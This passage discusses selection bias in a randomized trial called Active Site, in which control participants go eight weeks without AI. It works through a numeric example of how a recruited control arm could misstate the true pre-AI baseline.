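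Fewer suitable people are available as AI becomes part of ordinary study and work. Active Site accepted only people who agreed to random assignment, so anyone unwilling to spend eight weeks without AI stayed out of the trial. Their absence hardly matters when few people refuse, but if most do, the control arm will consist of an unusual minority. Suppose that without AI, heavy AI users would succeed 4% of the time and everyone else 10%, and that the two groups are equally large. The true baseline is 7%, but a trial that recruits only the second group will measure 10%.

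The error could also go the other way, since people who volunteer to work without AI may include some who have never been good at finding information online. Even a representative control arm would gradually stop measuring the pre-AI baseline. Students who have used AI since school may never have learned to search the literature or solve problems without it. If researchers take it away for eight weeks, they will observe how people cope with losing a familiar tool, and those people may find the work much harder than someone in 2021 who had never had AI.
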